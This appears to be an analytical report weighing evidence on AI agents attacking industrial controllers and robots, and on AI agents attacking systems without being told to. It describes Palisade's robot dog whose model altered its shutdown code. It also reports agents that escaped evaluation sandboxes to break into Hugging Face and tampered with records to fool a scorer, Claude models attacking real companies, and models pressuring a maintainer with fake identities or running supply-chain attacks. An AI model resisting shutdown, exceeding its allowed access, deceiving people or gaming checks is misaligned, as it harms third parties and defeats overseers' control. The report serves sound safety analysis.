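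AISI found that one open-weight model trailed the frontier by four to seven months on its cyber tests, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. If planning attacks on industrial systems follows the same pattern, the low open-weight scores in the Frenos study could also be out of date within a year. This is an extrapolation, and Key4biz stresses that the Frenos study doesn't show that open-weight models will necessarily catch up, or when they might.

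### An industrial hacking contest and a test with Claude

In October 2025 an AI agent entered an industrial security contest run by Dragos, along with more than 1,000 teams. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025) reports that the agent solved 32 of 34 challenges and came sixth. It led between the seventh and eighth hours, and its makers paused it halfway through the 48-hour contest.

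The paper comes from Alias Robotics, the company that makes the agent, and it presents the results favourably. It reports that the agent was 37% faster to 10,000 points than the average of the top five human teams, but slow starters lowered that average speed. The agent took about five hours and 25 minutes, only ten minutes less than the fastest human team.

People also helped the agent by fetching the challenges, submitting its answers and giving it minimal hints, and the agent used every official hint available. The challenges were puzzles about recorded network traffic, log files and suspicious programs, similar to the work of investigating a break-in. The result is good evidence that AI can interpret industrial data but weak evidence that it can disrupt a plant.

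On 1 September 2026, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reported that, in tests on actual devices, Claude could help hackers develop attack strategies against PLCs of kinds that water utilities use. This supports the claim that AI can assist an attacker, but an attacker who exploits a flaw in a controller has not yet caused a physical effect.

### PLCBench: real controllers, simulated processes

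Zhou and colleagues tested that last step in PLCBench, which they completed in August 2026. The agent starts with a working network connection to a PLC. It is told the controller's address, what kind of process the controller runs and what harm to cause. It has to work out how to communicate with that make of controller, what the control program does, and which stored value belongs to which pump or heater.

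Zhou and colleagues ran a hardware-in-the-loop test, in which real controllers run a simulated process. They used four commercial controllers, made by Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi. A computer calculated how the tanks and heaters would respond to each command and sent sensor readings back to the controller. An agent could therefore cause an overflow in the simulation without spilling any water.

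The tests paired four controllers with four processes: a single tank, a heater, a heated mixing tank and a set of four connected tanks. Each of five AI models attempted every pairing three times, for a total of 240 runs (4 × 4 × 5 × 3). Each run had a limit of 100 actions and one hour.

AI agents sometimes report successes they haven't achieved, as Claude did in the 2025 spying campaign. Zhou and colleagues therefore ignored the agents' own accounts and scored each run from a log of the agent's actions, a recording of the network traffic, a list of the controller values that affect the process, and a trace of the simulated process. They applied fixed rules to these records, with no human or AI judge.

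PLCBench also checked every set-up before testing any agents on it. It first let the set-up run untouched for an hour, to make sure that agents wouldn't get credit for a harmful state that the process reached by itself. It then ran a script written with full knowledge of the set-up, to make sure that agents wouldn't fail only because the harmful state was unreachable. These checks make PLCBench a much more convincing measurement than the Frenos study.

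### Where the runs stopped

| Stage reached | Runs (of 240) | Share of runs from the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Found the controller's service | 191 | 80% |
| Read data from it | 142 | 74% |
| Wrote any value | 141 | 99% |
| Altered a value linked to the process | 137 | 97% |
| Disrupted the process for 5 seconds | 115 | 84% |
| Held the full harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 | 65% |

Most failures occurred at two points. In 98 runs the agent never read any data from the controller, usually because it couldn't work out how to communicate with it. The agents read data in all 60 runs on the Siemens controller and 58 of 60 on the Schneider, but in only 12 of 60 on the Beckhoff and 12 of 60 on the Mitsubishi. Three of the five models never read data from either the Beckhoff or the Mitsubishi, and those three models account for 72 of the 98 failures.

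This is weak evidence that an unusual controller protects its owner. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues replaced the four makes with a software controller that used one common protocol, and the agents then altered a relevant value in all 60 runs. Two models also overcame the difficulty on the real controllers. An unfamiliar protocol is an obstacle only until a model learns it or someone supplies the right software. The experiment on real controllers also included only one of each make, so the differences between makes may come from how each one was set up.

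Agents that could read from a controller could almost always write to it too, because the researchers had deliberately left the controllers open to changes. The 99% in the table is therefore not evidence of how agents would perform against controllers whose owners restrict write access.

The other main group is the 62 runs that failed after the agent had altered a relevant value. Here the difficulty depended on the process:

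| Process | State the agent had to hold for 30 seconds | Successes, of runs that altered a relevant value |
|---|---|---|
| Single tank | Level above 85% | 25 of 34 |
| Heater | Temperature above 130°C | 20 of 36 |
| Heated mixing tank | Level above 85% and temperature above 60°C | 19 of 34 |
| Four connected tanks | One tank above 85%, another between 45% and 60% | 11 of 33 |

The control programs counteracted some of the agent's actions. In the heater process, for example, an automatic cut-out acted above 135°C, so an agent that simply turned the heat up would trigger cooling before the 30 seconds had passed. With the four tanks, the agent had to fill one while keeping the level of another within a narrow band, even though the tanks affected each other. These results clearly show Assante and Lee's distinction between simple disruption and precise control.

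The overall success rate of 31% hides a large difference between the models:

| Model | Successful runs (of 48) | Pairings with at least one success (of 16) | Pairings with three successes (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 38 | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 0 |

GPT 5.5 produced half of all the successes. Without it, the success rate falls from 31% to 19% (37 of 192 runs). The overall rate therefore depends on which models Zhou and colleagues chose, and a forecaster should look at the best model instead, since attackers can choose too. GPT 5.5 succeeded every time in only nine of the 16 pairings. Refusals counted as failed runs, so a low score can reflect refusals as well as a lack of skill.

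The results by model also weaken the case against Brian Proctor's view that the second half of an attack is easy. On these simulated processes, his view was wrong for most of the models but nearly right for the best one, GPT 5.5. After altering a relevant value, GPT 5.5 held the harmful state in 38 of 40 runs, while the other four models together did so in 37 of 97. GPT 5.5 accounted for only two of the 62 late failures.

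In AISI's tests, GPT 5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and AISI reported no completion of Cooling Tower by that model. These results don't show that it could get from a company's office network to its industrial equipment. Multiplying its success rates on the two halves of such an attack wouldn't mean much, because they come from different networks, budgets and software.

To test how much the agents benefit from seeing more of the process, Zhou and colleagues repeated 90 runs on the Siemens and Schneider controllers, excluding the single tank, with extra measurements and recent trends. Successful runs rose from 38 to 57. The agents were no better at communicating with the controller, but among runs that altered a relevant value, the success rate rose from 44% to 64%. An attacker who can also see the operators' data is therefore more dangerous. Zhou and colleagues recommend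 that permission to view detailed data should not automatically include permission to change settings.

The PLCBench result also bears on the idea that a lack of expertise protects industrial plants. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports a prediction by the security company Kaspersky that the industrial problems firms now put to public AI models will add up to knowledge that attackers can use. The agents in PLCBench gained knowledge more directly. They started without knowing the particular set-up and learned some of it from the controller's replies and the behaviour of the process.

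### Real equipment at Booz Allen

Booz Allen's test in October 2026 came the closest of these tests to a physical effect, because real machinery moved. Its laboratory in Virginia imitated a factory, with hundreds of devices, real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), AI models achieved all eight of the firm's objectives, the last of which was to take over the arm and move it. In one run, a model got from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. The operators had told the models only which parts of the network were in bounds.

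This test was broader than PLCBench, since the models had to find their own way to the equipment, but it is weaker as a measurement. Help Net Security doesn't report the number of attempts or a failure rate, so "all eight" may mean that the models achieved each objective once after many tries. People also had to approve every physical action, which was sensible but means the models didn't complete the attack entirely by themselves. Security tools slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, and one controller initially rejected a stop command.

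The test shows that current models can move real equipment in a laboratory built to resemble a factory, but not how often they would succeed in a real factory. Moving an arm is also easier than controlling a process such as the four tanks, where a wrong adjustment can undo the previous adjustment.

### What the tests make too easy

PLCBench starts at the controller, and AISI's ranges start with the attacker already inside the network. In Monterrey, by contrast, Claude never got past a login page. A well-separated plant would present several such obstacles, and PLCBench's 31% does not account for any of them.

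The tests also left out defenders. AISI's ranges had no security staff and no penalty for setting off alerts, and AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Zhou and colleagues didn't test how operators would respond or measure how much time they would have had. In 40 of their runs, the process was abnormal for at least five seconds but not for the 30 seconds that counted as success. An operator might have noticed the problem in some of these runs, and in some of the successful ones.

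The simulated processes are also much faster than most real ones. According to the equations Zhou and colleagues published, the level in the single tank can rise from half full to 85% in about eight seconds, whereas the change at Oldsmar would have taken more than a day to reach the water supply. An agent in the simulation can therefore try a value, see the result and try another within a minute. At a real waterworks, it might wait hours to learn whether a guess was right, which would give staff time to discover the agent.

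PLCBench also included only set-ups that a fully informed script had already driven into the harmful state. A fair test of the agents required this, but it made every simulated plant vulnerable by design, so the success rate doesn't measure the share of real plants that an agent could disrupt. The harmful states were fairly mild. A tank at 85% hasn't overflowed, and Zhou and colleagues say they didn't study equipment damage or effects across a whole plant. The protective logic ran inside the controller the agent was attacking, not in a separate safety system.

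Artificial weaknesses can also raise scores. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes another Booz Allen study, in which models scored near the maximum against a flaw the researchers had planted, but all nine frontier models scored zero against a genuine flaw in a large piece of software. That failure could become outdated as quickly as the one at Cooling Tower, but for now it is a reason to distrust results from targets that testers deliberately made vulnerable.

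### What the tests make too hard

Many of the PLCBench agents ran out of time or actions. Of the runs that failed after a relevant write, all 22 on the four tanks and 20 of the 26 on the two heated processes ended at one of these limits. A real intruder can spend months inside a network, as the attackers in Poland did, though more time wouldn't necessarily have made those runs succeed.

The agents' tools were basic too. Harry Thomas of Frenos told Sabin that a better harness, the software that feeds a model information and carries out its actions, could have improved the results of the planning study. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk". The firm has an interest in this conclusion, since the paper's subtitle calls for faster work on AI offence and defence. But its own results support the claim, because its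 ranking of the models disappeared when the software mentioned in The Next Web's title was added. Configuration can also affect whether a model refuses a task. One model declined a task because it had no credentials, while a related model tuned for cyber work did the same task.

Newer models would probably do better than the five tested in PLCBench. Those five did not include Mythos Preview, and Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model than the best one they tested, to help write their paper.

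PLCBench's rules also banned the crudest attacks, which use the controller's management functions. These would include stopping the controller or locking out its owner, which is how attackers disrupted plants in Poland and Minnesota. PLCBench measures skill at the harder task of steering a process into a chosen state, so a model that fails at this might still be able to shut a plant down.

An attacker doesn't need to succeed every time. Sonnet 5 succeeded at least once in five of the 16 pairings, though never in all three attempts. The campaign in July reached about 100 water systems, and a 10% success rate against 100 similar targets would still mean ten disruptions. Repetition helps less when a model always fails on the same equipment, as three of the models did on the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi controllers, but the attacker can then move on to another make.

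The net effect of these errors depends on the plant. At a small waterworks with a controller on the open internet, the access that PLCBench gives the agent is realistic. The absence of defenders may be too, since the operator in Braham found the stopped pump only when he came in on Monday morning. For such a plant, PLCBench mainly exaggerates how fast and simple the process is. For a large refinery with separated networks, round-the-clock staff and an independent safety system, almost every simplification makes the agent's task easier, and PLCBench's success rates are a poor guide to the risk.

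Better tests are possible. AISI plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to find weaknesses in a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant by imitating attacks on it. In July, the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) announced Stormbreaker, a dedicated government-built test environment for AI agents in power and industrial systems. The most useful addition to PLCBench would be an operator at the control screen and a tank that fills at its real speed.

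## Experiments on hacking and misusing robots

Researchers can buy a robot and try to hack it, but few can experiment on a working water plant. The results of robot experiments have led to warnings that conflate four claims: that a robot has a security flaw, that an AI agent can find or exploit it, that people can make a robot controlled by a language model act harmfully, and that an AI would attack or seize robots without being told to. There is plenty of evidence for the first claim but hardly any for the last.

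In 2025 a German security firm found that Unitree's Go1 robot dogs came with an undisclosed remote connection that let anyone with the right key view their cameras. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, called this "exactly the kind of thing a superintelligence would want to exploit" in his newsletter, *Import AI 408*. The finding shows that the robot was badly secured, but it isn't evidence of what an AI would want.

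### Flaws in the robots

Many published security flaws are in robots made by Unitree, a Chinese company, probably because its robot dogs and humanoids are cheap enough for researchers to buy. The number of flaws therefore doesn't show that its robots are less secure than others.

In September 2025 two researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Wi-Fi on four Unitree robot models. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), an attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of the robot's computer. The researchers' published demonstration only rebooted the robot, but they said infected robots could infect others nearby. Unitree, which had stopped answering them in July, said on 29 September that it had completed most of the fixes.

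A year later Olivier Laflamme, another security researcher, disclosed two more ways to take over a Unitree humanoid, the G1 EDU. He reproduced the flaws on four robots, according to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), a Russian report. The flaws gave him control of the computer that runs the camera, speaker and motors. The report doesn't describe any harmful movement, though control of that computer would presumably make it possible.

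Laflamme's work was in the news again in December, and anyone counting new discoveries could mistake it for one. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Unitree released new firmware on 1 September that is supposed to block the attack, but Laflamme hasn't checked it.

The same article describes a public database of robot flaws, launched on 2 December by a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference. Of its 255 records about robots, 167 describe flaws that an attacker could use over a network without logging in. The group judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety, but stressed that this was its own analysis and not a count of attacks. VicOne, which helped build the database and sells robot security, is less careful in its press release. It combines incidents and vulnerability disclosures into a single figure of "more than 20" over 18 months,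 so all of them could be disclosures.

### How much did the AI do?

For *Cybersecurity AI: Humanoid Robots as Attack Vectors*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) installed an AI agent called CAI on a G1's own computer. CAI comes from Alias Robotics, which entered an agent in the Dragos contest. CAI listed the robot's network connections, looked for weaknesses and drew up possible attacks on Unitree's servers. One server rejected its attempt to log in anonymously. The researchers prepared further logins using the robot's certificate but withheld them for ethical reasons.

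The AI mapped a target and prepared an attack, but the paper doesn't report that it broke into a server or moved the robot. People had given it initial access to the robot's computer. It didn't use the robot's body, so a hacked laptop with the same network access could have served the same purpose.

The paper's claims about surveillance also go further than its measurements. In a ten-minute recording, the researchers saw the robot send data about its battery, joints and orientation to outside servers every five minutes. They acknowledge they couldn't confirm that the robot sent sound or video in this way, yet the abstract calls the robot a "covert surveillance node". The paper also has a table that lists the G1 as having no hard-coded secrets, although the text describes secret keys built into every unit.

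*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), a longer report on the same work, called such robots "pre-positioned cyber weapons awaiting activation" and concluded that only AI security agents could defend against AI attackers. Mayoral-Vilches has a commercial interest in that conclusion because his company sells robot security and develops CAI. Press coverage added to the alarm. *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad* (Piacente, 2026) told Spanish readers that the G1 could potentially launch a large-scale cyberattack, although the agent had not completed a single login.

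A later study from Alias Robotics has better evidence. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI: Hacking Consumer Robots in the AI Era*, gave CAI the names of three products, a lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window cleaner, and reported 38 flaws. The effects differed considerably:

| Robot | Data access | Control and motion |
|---|---|---|
| Lawnmower | Location and operating data from a fleet of 267 | Could send commands to the fleet; no report of moving other people's mowers |
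| Exoskeleton | Owners' details and company support emails | Found exposed motor commands; described injury as a potential risk |
| Window cleaner | Product data from the cloud service | Tested 16 commands, including motor control and direction |

The window-cleaning robot provides the clearest evidence of physical control. The researchers also warn that an attacker could switch off the suction while the robot is on a window, but they do not report doing this.

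It is harder to tell how much of the work CAI did by itself, because human operators guided the tests and stepped in when the agent reached the manufacturers' cloud systems. According to the abstract, the flaws would previously have taken "months of specialized security research" to find. But in the study's own comparison, CAI took about seven hours and human experts would have taken an estimated 33, and the researchers say these times are not controlled measurements. A separate human-led team that examined the exoskeleton got similar results in about five hours.

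*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) gives a rough idea of what people can do. It describes how Laflamme and a colleague spent seven days hacking a Unitree Go2 robot dog and found several flaws. The consumer robot study didn't test this robot, so the times aren't comparable. Both men also co-wrote that study, so this isn't an independent check on its estimates.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that "anyone" with modern AI tools can now do such work, but their operators were professional robot hackers. To test the claim, they would have to give CAI to beginners and compare their results with those of beginners without it.

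An accident in February 2026 came closer to such a test. Sammy Azdoufal, an engineer, wanted to drive his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. Tom's Hardware's *User accidentally gains control of over 6,700 robot vacuums* reports that he used Claude Code to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. The servers then gave him access to the cameras, maps and controls of thousands of other people's vacuums. Claude helped him reach the flaw, but he got access because DJI's servers were missing a check. This is a very small sample of one person, who worked with AI, although the coverage mentions no background in robot hacking.

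*Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026) is an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. The stated reason for including the case is that the vacuums navigate autonomously, and it doesn't involve Claude. A count of the monitor's entries therefore wouldn't show how often people use AI to hack robots.

### Robots that follow harmful instructions

In experiments, researchers have bypassed the safeguards on robots controlled by language models and made them take harmful physical actions. In a 2026 experiment at Binghamton University, a robot cut at a plastic hand with a plastic knife. Popular Science covered the experiment under the headline "AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers", which doesn't mention that the hand and knife were plastic. The researchers had tampered with the language model beforehand, so a real attacker would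 first need to do the same or persuade the robot's owner to use a compromised model.

These experiments show that a language model's refusals do not reliably prevent a robot from causing harm. People chose the harmful action in each case, so the experiments provide no evidence that the model would have chosen it itself.

### A robot dog and its shutdown button

On 12 February 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, published *Technical Report: Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*. In the experiment, a language model controlling a real robot dog was assigned to patrol a room. It could see through the dog's camera and send movement commands. The room contained a large red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", which would switch the robot off at its next action. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes changed the shutdown code so that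 the robot would keep running.

This happened in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot dog and 52 of 100 in simulation. Ten trials are too few to show that the model was more obedient when it controlled the physical robot.

Palisade had earlier run similar tests without a robot. Researchers at Google DeepMind objected in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that Palisade had given the models two conflicting instructions, to finish the task and to allow shutdown, without telling them which took priority. When they specified that shutdown took priority, the models stopped resisting it. If the models had wanted to survive, they would presumably have resisted anyway.

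Palisade's follow-up, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, found that clearer instructions reduced the behaviour but didn't always remove it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, a larger study of 13 models, also found that the results depended heavily on the wording. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for 12 of those models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

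Explicit instructions to allow shutdown also made the behaviour less common with the robot dog, but did not eliminate it in simulation. Ambiguous instructions therefore seem to explain part of the result, but perhaps not all of it. Either way, the dog was continuing a patrol that people had assigned, and it did not attack anyone or take over another machine. The experiment tests whether a model will give up control of a robot it already has, which matters for safety but falls well short of showing that AI would seize robots unprompted.

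Like Alias Robotics, Palisade has an interest in alarming results, because it raises money by warning about loss of control over AI. But it disclosed that clearer instructions weakened the effect, which counts in its favour.

### Takeovers outside the laboratory

Hostile takeovers of robots have happened in people's homes. In 2024 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that hackers had taken control of Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities and shouted abuse through the machines' speakers. The reports didn't suggest that AI was involved. The DJI case wasn't hostile, because Azdoufal reported what he had found. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* says DJI considers the problem resolved.

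Videos of violent robots need more caution. Newsbeast, a Greek news site, describes a clip in which a humanoid robot in a Russian electronics shop kicks and punches at a customer who had pushed it. Nobody has established whether the shop staged the scene. The article also describes other incidents, including a robot in China that kicked its operator and one that slapped a child during a dance show. The article presents these other incidents as malfunctions, so they are evidence that robots can hurt people by accident and shouldn't be counted as attacks.

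### From one robot to many

A flaw in one robot can threaten thousands of others only if they share the flawed software. NIST's vulnerability record *CVE-2025-35027* says that all Unitree models use firmware from the same original codebase, so it is reasonable to suspect that a flaw in one model affects others, but researchers still have to check each one. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed whether the flaws Laflamme found affect other Unitree robots.

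Bluetooth limits how far an attack can travel. An infection that passes from robot to robot grows only if each infected robot infects more than one other on average. Suppose an infected robot meets four vulnerable robots and has a 20% chance of infecting each. It will infect 0.8 others on average, and the outbreak will probably die out. If it meets 20 in a warehouse, it will infect four on average, and the outbreak will grow until few vulnerable robots are left.

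Laflamme demonstrated one step of such an outbreak, from one G1 robot to another in the same room. Unitree had already changed its cloud service in July, which broke that version of the attack. GCVE (2025), a European vulnerability database, lists a proof of concept for the 2025 flaw but marks the attack as not automatable. That conflicts with Makris and Finisterre's claim that the attack could spread by itself, and the reboot they published doesn't show whether it can.

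Cloud links let attackers reach robots from any distance. Shark vacuums had a flaw that let someone use one vacuum's certificate to command others in the same cloud region. A researcher tested this on two vacuums he owned, then monitored the region for a day and saw signs of the command feature on about 674,000 vacuums. These may have been exposed, but he did not take control of them. The manufacturer fixed the flaw through the cloud in July, without owners having to install anything. Cloud flaws can therefore put a whole fleet at risk at once, but the manufacturer can also fix them quickly once somebody reports them.

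Whether a hacked robot can hurt someone also depends on its other protections. A stop button that cuts power to the motors, or a separate safety controller that limits speed and force, can still work after an attacker takes over the main computer. A stop that depends on software the attacker or the AI can change gives much less protection, as Palisade's red button showed. Spain's cybersecurity agency has also warned that an attacker on the local network could lock out the operator of a Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces use. Gaining control of a robot's motors in an experiment therefore does not show that the robot would injure someone if its independent protections were working.

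### What a convincing demonstration would record

| Claim | Records needed |
|---|---|
| The robot has a flaw | Model and software version, number of robots tested, the attacker's starting access and distance |
| An AI agent can exploit it | Every human instruction and intervention, failed attempts, and a comparison with people who don't have the agent |
| People can make the robot act harmfully | Success rate, the resulting motion, and which safety systems were switched on |
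| An AI would seize robots unprompted | Instructions with no hostile goal, clear priority for shutdown, a harmless way to finish the task, and every trial |

Whenever a test involves motion, a camera or sensor that the robot doesn't control should record it, because a logged command doesn't prove that the motor moved. PLCBench likewise tracked the simulated process and ignored the agents' own accounts. To support a claim about a fleet, researchers would also need to test robots at several sites, with their owners' permission, and count those that the attack failed to reach.

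Manufacturers may have to produce some of this evidence. HeadTopics' *ロボットの認識・動作に及ぶサイバーリスク、VicOneが実機を用いた攻撃デモで可視化* reports that, from 20 January 2027, European rules will require that malicious interference with the control systems of machines, including robots, doesn't lead to dangerous situations. A useful test would measure how long a robot takes to stop moving when a person presses the emergency stop while an attacker controls the robot's main computer.

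## Evidence on whether AI agents attack without being told to

The robot experiments gave hardly any evidence that an AI would attack on its own initiative. But in 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. Most of the documented cases began during tests of hacking skill, so it is hard to tell whether agents would behave the same way during ordinary work or in an industrial plant.

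### Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, which requires an agent to exploit a given weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computers without internet access, but could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

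According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents used flaws in the package server to reach the internet and turned the server into a message board. Between 11 and 13 July they used login details that others had left exposed online, found previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems and ran their own code on dozens of its servers. They obtained credentials, some private data and, according to OpenAI's technical report, four private code repositories. They later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

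Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying why the agents acted as they did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The attackers seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to generate the flags, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

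At least some of the agents had noticed the boundary. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed this against its goal. But nothing suggests that they were trying to do damage. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, though they tampered with records to fool the scorer.

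METR's investigation had limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and nearly all the transcripts covered a single week. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. METR also admits that some of its drafting decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. The break-in is not in doubt, because Hugging Face disclosed it four days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own agents. Why OpenAI's agents did it is less certain, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what caused its behaviour.

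### Three break-ins by Claude

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Each time, its task was to find a flag in a fictional scenario. Because of a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the test environment, Anthropic had wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access.

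In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials stolen from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the sixth run, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

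These incidents are weaker examples of AI-initiated attacks than the Hugging Face incident, because a person had ordered an attack and Claude mostly mistook real machines for fictional ones. Anthropic considers them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions. That interpretation is convenient for Anthropic, whose own evidence counts partly against it. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but that didn't make it stop. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, then decided that it must be in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026.

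### AISI's incident and the Medicare portal

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI gave the models open internet access, mainly so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous activity. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

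The agents were trying to solve the task they were given. In some runs, AISI's faulty instructions made the task look impossible within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but didn't explain how they could use the internet.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. That is a fair criticism of the set-up, but open access doesn't explain why an agent would invent people to deceive a stranger. The agent may have thought the stranger was part of the test, but AISI says its evidence on this is mixed.

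Much less is known about the Australian case, from June. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent accessed both public and non-public files. The article doesn't describe the agent's task, the access it was supposed to have or its apparent reason for breaking in, so the case adds to the number of break-ins but provides little evidence about their cause.

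### How often it happened

| Test | Agents or runs that crossed the line | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ExploitGym | about 700 agents | tens of thousands | a few per cent at most |
| Anthropic's review | 6 runs | 141,006 | 0.004% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 9 runs | 43 | 21% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 run | 35 | 3% |
| AISI, five other models | 0 runs | 44 | 0% |

The shares for Mythos 5 at AISI and for Anthropic's review differ by a factor of about 5,000, so a forecaster's estimate of how likely AI agents are to attack would depend heavily on which one they used. One likely reason for the difference is that the agents had different opportunities to attack. AISI gave its agents access to the open internet, whereas Anthropic doesn't say how many of its 141,006 runs had a working connection.

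The counts also overstate how many agents acted independently. OpenAI's agents recruited each other through the message board, so the 700 participants are closer to one incident than to 700 independent attacks. At AISI, one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

OpenAI's figures include something close to a controlled comparison. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. Being stuck on a task seems to be a major cause of the behaviour, though hard tasks may also have kept agents running longer and given them more time to find the board.

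It is unclear how new this behaviour is. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported in December 2025 that none of the models AISI had tested showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour. Seven months later, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and The Decoder lists attacks on systems outside the test target among the common methods of cheating. More capable models probably explain part of the change, but people had also started looking harder. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, and nobody noticed it for three months.

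### The simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, in a simulation where it could carry out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. Help Net Security reports that Astra did this without being asked in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the classifiers that would normally block this activity.

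AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed, local systems. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human employee might also have taken the reply as approval, so some of these attacks are hard to call unauthorised.

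The percentages would fit 14 runs out of 48 for Astra and 3 out of 48 for Sol. If so, Astra's true rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 43%, and Sol's from about 2% to 17%. Astra's true rate in this test would very probably be higher than Sol's, but GPT-5.5 could still have a true rate of up to 6% despite having no such runs.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* adds that earlier attempts had failed in the scenario, and that other AI models simulated the response to every action. AISI mainly worries that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. This could bias the result in either direction, since a model might attack more if it thinks nobody can get hurt, or less if it thinks somebody is watching.

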